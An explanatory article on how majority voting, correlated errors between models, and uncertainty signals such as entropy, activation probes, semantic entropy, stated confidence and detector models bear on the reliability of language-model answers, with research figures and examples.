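Sometimes none of the samples is right, so no vote could succeed. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, had three open reasoning models attempt 150 competition problems with 16 samples each. The majority vote was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the correct answer appeared among the 16 samples in only 43% of cases.

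### Combining prompts and models

Developers can vary the prompt and combine the results instead of repeating the same one. Wang and colleagues tried this with the model LaMDA-137B on GSM8K, where one greedy answer was right 17.1% of the time. Accuracy was 18.6% with voting across three sets of worked examples, 19.2% with voting across 40 orderings of the same examples, and 27.7% with voting over 40 sampled solutions to one prompt. The varied prompts used greedy decoding, so each gave only one solution. Varying the prompt can still help with an error that recurs across samples, as in tests by Faghih and colleagues, where rewording a question often led to the right answer.

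Asking several different models seems safer, since different companies train them. But the calculation for independent votes fails if the models tend to be wrong about the same questions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

Here $k$ is the number of models and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. Kohli had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and found an average correlation of 0.391. The panel was therefore worth

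$$\frac{9}{1+8\times0.391} \approx 2.2$$

independent votes. At that correlation, no number of models would be worth more than 2.6.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time, but would have been right about 94% of the time if its members had erred independently. The best single model scored 71.8%, and on two other datasets the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters, even with access to the correct answers.

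However, a user doesn't always know which model is best. The nine models averaged 67.5% on the main dataset, so the panel scored 4.5 points higher than a model picked at random would on average. Kohli also took the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included many sentences on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may have been reasonable readings.

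### How often models share a mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice among the wrong options. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

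In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 agreed on wrong statements more often than expected by chance.

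Switching to another company's model may help less than it seems. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured how strongly models' errors correlated when they judged which of two answers was better. The average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Gemini models. Leading models shared fewer errors with open models than with one another, so a more varied panel might do better.

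Part of this agreement would arise even between models with nothing in common. Test writers often include one tempting wrong option, so unrelated models can choose the same wrong answer more often than random guessing would predict. If the answer key is wrong, two models that are both right will seem to share an error. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs that GPT-4.1 and Claude share confident mistakes, and lists flawed questions among the possible reasons. Models may also agree less when they answer in their own words, as in the comparison by Tan and colleagues, where a second model rarely repeated the first one's consistent error.

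The highest correlation comes from forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. By Kohli's formula, the three together are worth about 1.2 independent votes. But forecasters also err together when an event occurs that nobody could have foreseen. The paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, though these come from earlier research.

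*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) concludes that combining models improves accuracy only to the extent that their errors differ. Adding a weaker model for variety can therefore reduce accuracy. Ma and Zhang let a stronger model overrule a weaker one's vote when enough of the stronger model's eight answers agreed. This improved on the weaker model at some settings, but a simple vote over those eight answers did at least about as well.

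### Whether stronger models still benefit

Loo (2025) argues in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* that voting has become wasteful because models now solve most problems on the first attempt. Twenty samples raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy on HotpotQA by only 0.4 percentage points. Fifteen samples raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on MATH-500 from 98% to 99.6%, but used about 15 times as many tokens. In these tests, a second model chose the most consistent answer instead of simply counting votes.

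Voting removed four-fifths of Gemini 2.5 Pro's remaining errors, although its score rose by only 1.6 points. The possible gain in points shrinks as a model approaches a perfect score, so the share of errors removed is a fairer measure for someone worried about errors. That share is still uncertain here, because the improvement comes from only four problems if Loo used 250 for this model, as for the smaller one.

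Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, separated the effect of reasoning from other differences between models. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B can each answer with or without a long stretch of reasoning, using the same parameters. Althoubi sampled eight answers per problem in both modes on five tests and measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match:

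$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of wrong answers and $n_a$ is the number of those that give answer $a$. If three of five wrong answers agree and the other two each differ from all the rest, $C$ is 6/20, or 0.3.

Reasoning made wrong answers more alike in all ten comparisons. On MATH-500, the chance that two wrong answers matched rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger one. The increase persisted in all nine comparisons still possible when Althoubi kept only problems on which both modes had made at least two errors. This restriction matters because the reasoning mode made fewer errors, and the remaining ones might have come from harder problems.

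Across all eight models in the study, voting over eight samples raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 1.1 percentage points for models that reasoned and 3.5 points for those that didn't. In both groups, it removed about 25% of the remaining errors. Reasoning made errors more likely to repeat across samples, but it also reduced the number of problems on which the vote could go wrong. The proportion of problems with fewer than four right answers out of eight fell from 36.9% to 13.6%.

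Althoubi tried seven ways of giving more weight to more confident answers, across 280 combinations of method, model and test. None reliably beat an equal vote.

### Branching partway through an answer

Ordinary voting generates every solution from the beginning, even if the solutions all start similarly. Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues (2026), in *Fork-Think with Confidence*, tried to avoid this repetition. Their method first generates up to 2,048 tokens with greedy decoding, then selects one position in this text, samples 32 continuations from there, and takes the most common final answer.

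They compared it with a vote over 32 complete solutions on two years of AIME problems and on GPQA Diamond.

| Model | Test | One sampled answer | Vote over 32 full solutions | Vote over 32 continuations | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 68.7% | 80.1% | 81.8% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 64.0% | 75.4% | 75.6% | 27% |
| Qwen3-8B | GPQA | 55.2% | 62.1% | 63.2% | 27% |
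| DeepSeek-8B | AIME 2024 | 80.0% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-8B | AIME 2025 | 75.3% | 83.3% | 82.4% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-8B | GPQA | 60.8% | 66.9% | 62.1% | 25% |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus | AIME 2024 | 67.3% | 77.8% | 77.0% | 8% |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus | AIME 2025 | 58.7% | 62.6% | 66.6% | 7% |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus | GPQA | 53.9% | 67.3% | 70.1% | 3% |

Both kinds of vote beat a single answer in every row, so voting still helps these models on hard problems. The difference between the two votes is small in most rows, and each AIME test has only 30 problems. Branching lost most clearly with DeepSeek-8B on GPQA, where it scored 4.8 points lower than the other vote.

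The formula that Al-Khalili and colleagues print probably selects branching points where the model is most confident, although they say they branch where it is least confident. The formula averages the logarithms of the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens and selects the position with the lowest average. With only two tokens, an even split gives an average of −0.69, while probabilities of 99% and 1% give −2.31, so the formula would select the position where the model is nearly certain.

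One of their tests fits this reading. They also tried branching at the highest average and at the highest entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, and the two used the same number of tokens and were equally accurate. On the AIME 2024 problems, DeepSeek-8B's accuracy was 86.0% with those two methods, the original one and ordinary voting. The results show that branching partway can save tokens, but not that branching at forking tokens helps.

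The shared text accounts for only part of the savings. Qwen3-8B's full solutions to AIME 2024 problems averaged about 21,000 tokens, so sharing at most 2,048 of them could save no more than about 10%. The continuations must also have been shorter than the corresponding parts of the full solutions.

With branching, unlike ordinary voting, every continuation inherits the text before the branch, including any mistake in it. If the greedy text about the British head of state already contains "2021", nearly all 32 continuations will name Queen Elizabeth.

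### Voting at every step

For long tasks, voting on each step can work better than voting on the finished result. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues tested this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) using the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes $2^{20}-1$ moves, or just over a million.

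They gave each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1 mini. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to write the next move and the resulting position. The software kept sampling until one answer was $k$ votes ahead of every other. If each sample is right with probability $p$ and all wrong samples agree, the right answer wins with probability

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}$$

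Meyerson and colleagues saw an error rate of roughly one in 1,000 in short responses. At that rate, a model sampled once per move would have almost no chance of getting a million moves right. Requiring the chosen answer for each move to lead by three votes raises the chance to about 99.9%. Their system used that lead and made no errors.

The same formula applies to an agent that gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time. If the agent cannot recover from errors, it has a 36% chance of completing the task. Requiring a lead of two votes at each step would raise this to 95%. A lead of three would raise it to 99.7% and take an average of about 3.3 samples per step.

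This works only if the right move is the most likely answer at every step. If its probability were 40% at just one of the million steps, voting until one answer led by three would get that step right only 23% of the time, and the whole task would usually fail. Some steps had unusually high error rates, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced repeated errors by discarding responses that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Responses over about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time.

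The puzzle also suited the method because it came with a known strategy and could be divided into small steps, each with one correct answer that software could compare exactly. Booking a trip or treating a patient is harder to divide this way. An agent must also finish voting before it acts, because voting can't reverse a payment that has already gone through.

### Essays, advice and code

Self-consistency needs answers that software can count, such as numbers or multiple-choice options. Wang and colleagues suggested that the method could extend to open-ended text if there were a good way to measure whether two answers agree. A developer could then group answers by meaning, or choose the one most similar to the rest.

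Keeping only the most common answer can discard the most useful one. If nine of ten answers recommend a painkiller and the tenth warns that it interacts with a medicine the user takes, the warning is lost. Merging all ten answers would keep the warning, but it could also keep any false statements in the other nine.

A second model can choose among the answers instead, but it may approve mistakes it would make itself. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models. The grader overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It underestimated stronger models because it marked their right answers as wrong when its own answer was wrong. The second model's choice may also vary between runs, as it did in *The Coin Flip Judge?*.

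Code can be checked by running it. Meyerson and colleagues note that leading coding systems often run whole candidate programs and take a majority vote over the outputs. This catches programs that crash or give unusual results, but if most of the candidates misread the request in the same way, the vote will select an output based on that misreading. Tests written by the same model may contain the same mistake.

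Ma and Zhang had a model write eight programs to check the answer to each math problem. If enough programs agreed on an answer that differed from the original vote, that answer replaced it. Requiring five to agree corrected 2.81 answers per 100 but made 0.67 correct ones wrong. Requiring six corrected 2.59 and made none wrong. Eight more attempts at ordinary reasoning by the same model rarely changed the vote. But a program can run and still solve the wrong problem, and most advice can't be turned into a program.

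### What it costs and who pays

The cost of ordinary voting rises almost in proportion to the number of samples. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, one Qwen3-8B answer to an AIME 2024 problem would cost about 2 cents, and a vote among 32 answers would cost about 67 cents.

Stopping early can reduce the computation that repeated sampling requires. Bahuguna tried accepting the most common of the first eight answers if it had at least three-quarters of the votes, and sampling all 64 otherwise. Accuracy stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the full vote, while the average number of samples fell to 40 for Qwen and 46 for Llama. Al-Khalili and colleagues tested another stopping rule, which roughly halved Qwen3-8B's token use on AIME 2024 without changing its accuracy. That rule generates answers one after another, so the user waits longer than if they all ran at once. Early stopping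 also saves the most computation when the first few answers agree, even if they all repeat the same mistake.

In principle, voting only where it helps would save much more computation. In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated that, for two very small models, this would get better results than always voting, with 23% to 30% of the computation. But they decided when to vote by checking which choice would be correct, which a developer can't do for a user's question.

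A developer who takes extra samples behind the scenes pays for the computation and may pass the cost on to all customers, including those with easy questions. The benefit goes mainly to users whose questions have unstable answers, and they can't tell that the vote has helped them. A developer therefore has less reason to pay for voting if wrong answers are rare or hard to trace. Users who repeat a question themselves spend their own time and perhaps part of a usage allowance.

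### Pressing "regenerate"

A user who presses "regenerate" also takes more samples, but doesn't usually count how often each answer appears. Regenerating helps more than a majority vote if the user can recognise a right answer, as a programmer can when the code has to pass a reliable test. If each answer is right 40% of the time, five attempts include at least one right answer 92% of the time, while a majority vote is right 32% of the time.

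Someone who takes several samples but can't recognise the right answer may choose the one they most want to hear. For example, a person who needs to see a doctor might hope to stay at home, and a chatbot might recommend staying at home on 20% of runs.

| What the person does | Chance of staying at home |
|---|---|
| Follows the first answer | 20% |
| Follows the majority of five answers | 6% |
| Regenerates up to four times, stopping at the first answer that recommends staying at home | 67% |

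The same five samples can therefore cut the risk by more than two-thirds or more than triple it. A developer could prevent this kind of selection by counting the answers and showing only the most common one, but then the user wouldn't see how much the answers disagreed.

Asking "Are you sure?" in the same conversation does not produce an independent sample, because the model generates its second answer from text that includes its first.

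An app could instead show several answers side by side. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) tested this and found no statistically significant effect on how trustworthy, reliable or humanlike people considered the system. In their comments, however, participants described checking the answers against one another. Some thought disagreement showed the breadth of the model's knowledge, and they valued different perspectives on subjective questions.

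That attitude suits a request for gift ideas better than a question about a medication dose. The experiment measured people's impressions of the system, but it didn't test whether seeing conflicting answers helped them choose better ones or kept them from acting on a wrong one.

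## Whether one answer can carry its own warning

A warning would mark the single answer for checking without changing it. Someone with time to check only 20 of 100 answers could use good warnings to choose the 20 most likely to be wrong. A warning could come from the model's token probabilities, its internal activity, disagreement between samples, its own statement of confidence, or a second model. Each source misses some kinds of error.

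### Why an uncertain token may not matter

The standard measure of how undecided a model is at one step is the *entropy* of its next-token distribution:

$$H = -\sum_w p(w)\,\log_2 p(w)$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. With two possible tokens, it reaches its maximum of 1 bit when each has a 50% probability. The table applies the formula to three choices with invented probabilities.

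| Choice | Probabilities | Entropy | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "company" or "company's" | 50% and 50% | 1.00 bits | Almost none |
| "2024" or "2021" | 70% and 30% | 0.88 bits | Usually decides which monarch the model names |
| "2021" or "2024" | 99.5% and 0.5% | 0.05 bits | Makes the answer wrong on nearly every run |

A warning based on entropy would flag the harmless choice first and miss the repeatable error.

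The "company" example comes from *Reasoning Pattern Matters* by Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), who trained Qwen3-8B to decide whether two figures in company reports refer to the same fact. They argue that high entropy often marks a choice between near-synonyms, so they test high-entropy tokens with rollouts. They take the five tokens with the highest entropy in an answer, try three alternatives to each, and sample ten continuations from every alternative. They count a token as a fork if more than half the continuations from any one alternative end in a different verdict. In one answer, the forks included "2024" where the model could have written "2023".

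Pang and colleagues support their criticism of entropy with a case study, but they do not measure how often entropy misleads. Their test can also give false positives, because it compares continuations from alternative tokens with the original answer rather than with other continuations that keep the original token. If the verdict were a coin toss regardless of the token, at least six of ten continuations from an alternative token would differ from the original answer 38% of the time. With three alternative tokens, the method would report a fork about 76% of the time.

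Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*. They took 500 mathematics problems that the small model Qwen3-1.7B solved in two to six of eight attempts, so that a single token could raise or lower the success rate. In each solution they picked one position, nearly always from the 5% with the highest entropy, and sampled 128 continuations from every token with a probability of at least 1%. The success rates after the best and worst tokens differed by 7.3 percentage points on average, and by more than 14.1 points at only a tenth of the positions.

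Even 7.3 points may be too high, because the estimates are noisy. If five tokens all had a true success rate of 50%, the best and worst of the five estimates would still differ by about 10 points on average, and at a true rate of 90% by about 6. So at most of the places where this model was least certain which token to choose, the choice did not change the success rate much.

Entropy is more useful when software follows it through a whole answer. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) summarizes how entropy changes over an answer with a few numbers, such as its slope, and uses them to predict whether the answer is right. Uncertainty fell more steeply and less evenly in correct solutions than in incorrect ones. Tan and colleagues tested five models on GSM8K and a set of logic puzzles called ProntoQA, and their best score was 0.807, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.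 The first few hundred tokens were enough for a score of 0.801, so a warning could appear before the model finishes.

### Who can see the probabilities

Most users of the leading models cannot apply any of this, because the companies do not release the probabilities. Google introduced them for Gemini in July 2025, when Dong (2025) wrote in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* that the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box". Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.0 Pro, according to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026). A developer who asked about this on Google's developer forum, in the thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, was told that the 3.X models no longer return them and that this was intended.

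Anthropic has never offered token probabilities for Claude. Its guide for developers used to OpenAI's software, *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, lists the field for them as "Always empty".

Whether OpenAI provides token probabilities depends on the model. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove requests for token probabilities unless they turn reasoning off. Developers can turn it off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Access can also be unreliable where it exists. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, developers got the probability of the chosen token from several GPT-5 models, but some requests for two or more alternatives, which a search for forks needs, ended in a server error.

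These limits already restrict what outsiders can test. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) compares ways of detecting doubtful actions by AI agents. Thirteen of the methods need token probabilities or internal data, so the researchers could not run any of them on three frontier models. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026), researchers tried several closed models and got usable probabilities only from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both from 2024.

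An article republished by O'Reilly, a technology publisher, calls the restrictions a policy choice and argues that they make models less reliable in medicine and law. It accepts that the companies have a reason for them, since competitors can use detailed output to train cheaper copies of a model, which is called distillation. It also notes that the major companies show only summaries of their models' reasoning. Probabilities for the visible answer alone would therefore miss a point in the hidden reasoning where a different token could have led to a different answer, and the outcome may be nearly settled by the time the visible answer begins.

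The article adds that Anthropic's newer models no longer let developers start an answer for the model to continue. Bigelow and colleagues needed both that feature and the token probabilities for their study of GPT-3.5, so outsiders could not repeat it on the newest Claude models. They can still send the same question many times and count the bad answers. This shows how likely a person who asks once is to get a bad answer, but not where an answer went wrong.

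### Reading a model's internal activity

A model computes each next-token distribution by passing the text through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. The activations might contain information that the text lacks about which answer the model is likely to reach. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, using Llama-3.2-3B and ten mathematics questions from AQuA. They measured the outcome distribution at each token with rollouts, then fitted a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the activations, to predict that distribution without rollouts.

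They scored the predictions by their *KL divergence* from the measured distribution:

$$D = \sum_k o_k \ln\frac{o_k}{q_k}$$

Here $o_k$ is the measured share of answer $k$ and $q_k$ is the predicted share. A perfect prediction scores zero. The probe averaged 0.11, about the error of predicting a 72–28 split when the true split is 50–50. Always predicting the most common answer scored 0.85.

Much of the information was in the text itself. When Zur and colleagues gave the same text to another model, Google's Gemma-2-2B, and fitted a probe to its activations, the score was 0.19, compared with 0.11 for Llama. The gap suggests that Llama's activations contain extra information about its own next steps, although Gemma is also smaller and may represent the text less well.

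Zur and colleagues have not shown that the probe could warn anyone about a new question. They fitted it on some tokens of an answer and tested it on others from the same answer. Since the odds often stay level for long stretches, a probe can do well on this test by predicting odds close to those of neighbouring tokens.

They also tested whether they could change the model's answer partway through its response. In one question, a seller makes a 10% profit by selling a book for 27.50, and the model has to find the profit or loss at 25.75. The book cost 25, so the right answer is a 3% profit. Llama wrote "loss" at token 114, and the outcome distribution moved sharply towards a 3% loss. Adding a suitable set of numbers to the activations before that token could often push the model towards the right answer, but doing so afterwards almost never worked. In this example, a warning would have been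 most useful just before "loss".

Yang and colleagues tested whether activations distinguish better tokens from worse ones at the same position. They fitted probes to the activations of Qwen3-1.7B without changing the model. Among pairs of candidate tokens whose measured success rates differed by at least 8 points, the best probe ranked the better token higher 58.7% of the time. Chance would give 50%, and ranking by the model's own token probabilities gave 50.9%, so the more probable token was hardly more likely to lead to a right answer.

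The 58.7% is biased upward because it is the highest result from many combinations of layer and probe size. Errors in the measured success rates lower it, because even a perfect probe would disagree with some of those rates. Probes fitted to shuffled success rates scored about 50%, and the method also beat chance on Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, so the signal appears to be real but weak.

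When a probe chose the token at up to 64 uncertain points per solution, accuracy on 100 new problems rose from 50.2% to 54.5%. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is 0.6 to 8.3 points. Picking at random among the plausible tokens gave 51.8%, so the probe's choices may account for less than 3 points of the gain.

No frontier company lets outsiders see its models' activations. A company could run a probe on its own model and show users the result, but it would first need a probe that works on new questions outside mathematics.

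### When samples disagree

Disagreement between samples is available for any model, because it needs only finished answers. Semantic entropy measures it by meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, then calculated the entropy of the groups:

$$H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_c p(c)\,\log_2 p(c)$$

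Here $p(c)$ is the share of answers in group $c$. Suppose ten answers about the British head of state are all worded differently. If all ten name King Charles, there is one group and the semantic entropy is zero, although the entropy of the ten separate texts is 3.3 bits. If seven name King Charles and three name Queen Elizabeth, the semantic entropy is 0.88 bits.

Farquhar and colleagues designed the measure to detect errors that change with the random seed, which they distinguished from errors that a model makes consistently because its training data were wrong. Tan and colleagues found the measure nearly useless on errors that all the samples shared.

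In the care-seeking studies, most of o4-mini-high's wrong answers came from cases where other runs gave the right advice, so a patient who asked several times would often have seen conflicting advice. When GPT-5.2 without reasoning was wrong, it usually gave the same wrong advice on every run, so a warning based on disagreement would have missed most of its errors.

Sampling several answers also multiplies the computation needed. *TrAC* (2026) describes a check that needs less, which takes one finished piece of reasoning, asks the model for the answer again, and tests whether it matches the original. Combined with the token-level uncertainty of the reasoning and with training on answers already marked right or wrong, this check outperformed agreement among eight full samples across five benchmarks and three model families. But the second answer is based on the same reasoning, including any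 mistakes in it, so the other parts of the method would have to detect those mistakes.

### Asking the model how sure it is

The easiest signal to obtain is a statement of confidence in the answer itself, such as "I am 80% confident". *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* recommends stated confidence as the more practical signal for comparing closed models because it doesn't depend on token probabilities. Stated confidence isn't necessarily accurate, though. GPT-3.5 stated high confidence in Mia Sara after it had written her name.

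Stated confidence is *calibrated* if answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at other levels. Calibrated confidence isn't necessarily a useful warning. Take the model that is always right on 80 questions and wrong half the time on the other 20. If it states 90% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, because on average 90 of its 100 answers are right. But the reader can't tell which 20 to check.

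A model can also warn the reader by declining to answer. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Of the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, the company reports the share that the model answered wrongly instead of declining. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives this share as 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. In October, the company reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

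If a model lacks the answer to 20 questions, a rate of 59% means about 12 wrong answers and 8 admissions, while a rate of 4% means about one wrong answer and 19 admissions. It is therefore more reassuring when Gemini 4 Argon answers at all. But the rate is not the chance that an answer is wrong, because a model that can't answer a few questions can guess on most of them and still give fewer wrong answers than a more cautious model that can't answer many.

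### A second model as the detector

A separate model can also estimate whether an answer is right. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained one on responses from seven language models. It processes each response once and does not need the language models' probabilities or activations. It scored 0.862 on new responses from those seven models. Hayes and colleagues report that it also worked on thirteen models whose responses were not in its training data.

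Because Pinocchio was trained on right and wrong answers rather than on disagreement between answers, it could in principle flag an error that a model repeats on every run. Part of its score may come from detecting difficult questions or weaker models, but a reader could still use a warning that a question is difficult.

A score of 0.862 leaves many false alarms. Suppose that such a detector flags 20% of right answers. If its ratings of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, it will flag about 76% of wrong ones. The value of a warning then depends on how often the model errs:

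| Wrong answers per 1,000 | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Share of warnings that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76 | 180 | 30% |
| 20 | 15 | 196 | 7% |

In the first row, a person who checks every flagged answer would check about a quarter of all answers and catch three-quarters of the errors. In the second, they would check almost as many answers but catch only 15 errors. As models become more accurate, a larger share of an equally good detector's flags will be false alarms, and people may learn to ignore the detector.

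### Whether people act on a warning

In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested warnings expressed in words. They asked 404 people to answer medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers contained phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Further analysis suggested this was because they accepted fewer wrong answers, although they still accepted some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

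A small change in wording can therefore determine whether a warning works. In the 2025 experiment on revealing randomness, showing people several answers and leaving them to notice the disagreement themselves had no significant effect on how reliable they considered the system.

People tend to trust a model's answer too much when it carries no warning. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, found that people overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with a model's usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people judged the model's accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

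Wording an explanation to match the model's confidence helps only where that confidence is a good guide to whether the answer is correct. An explanation matched to GPT-3.5's confidence at the end of the Mia Sara answer would have made readers surer of the wrong name.
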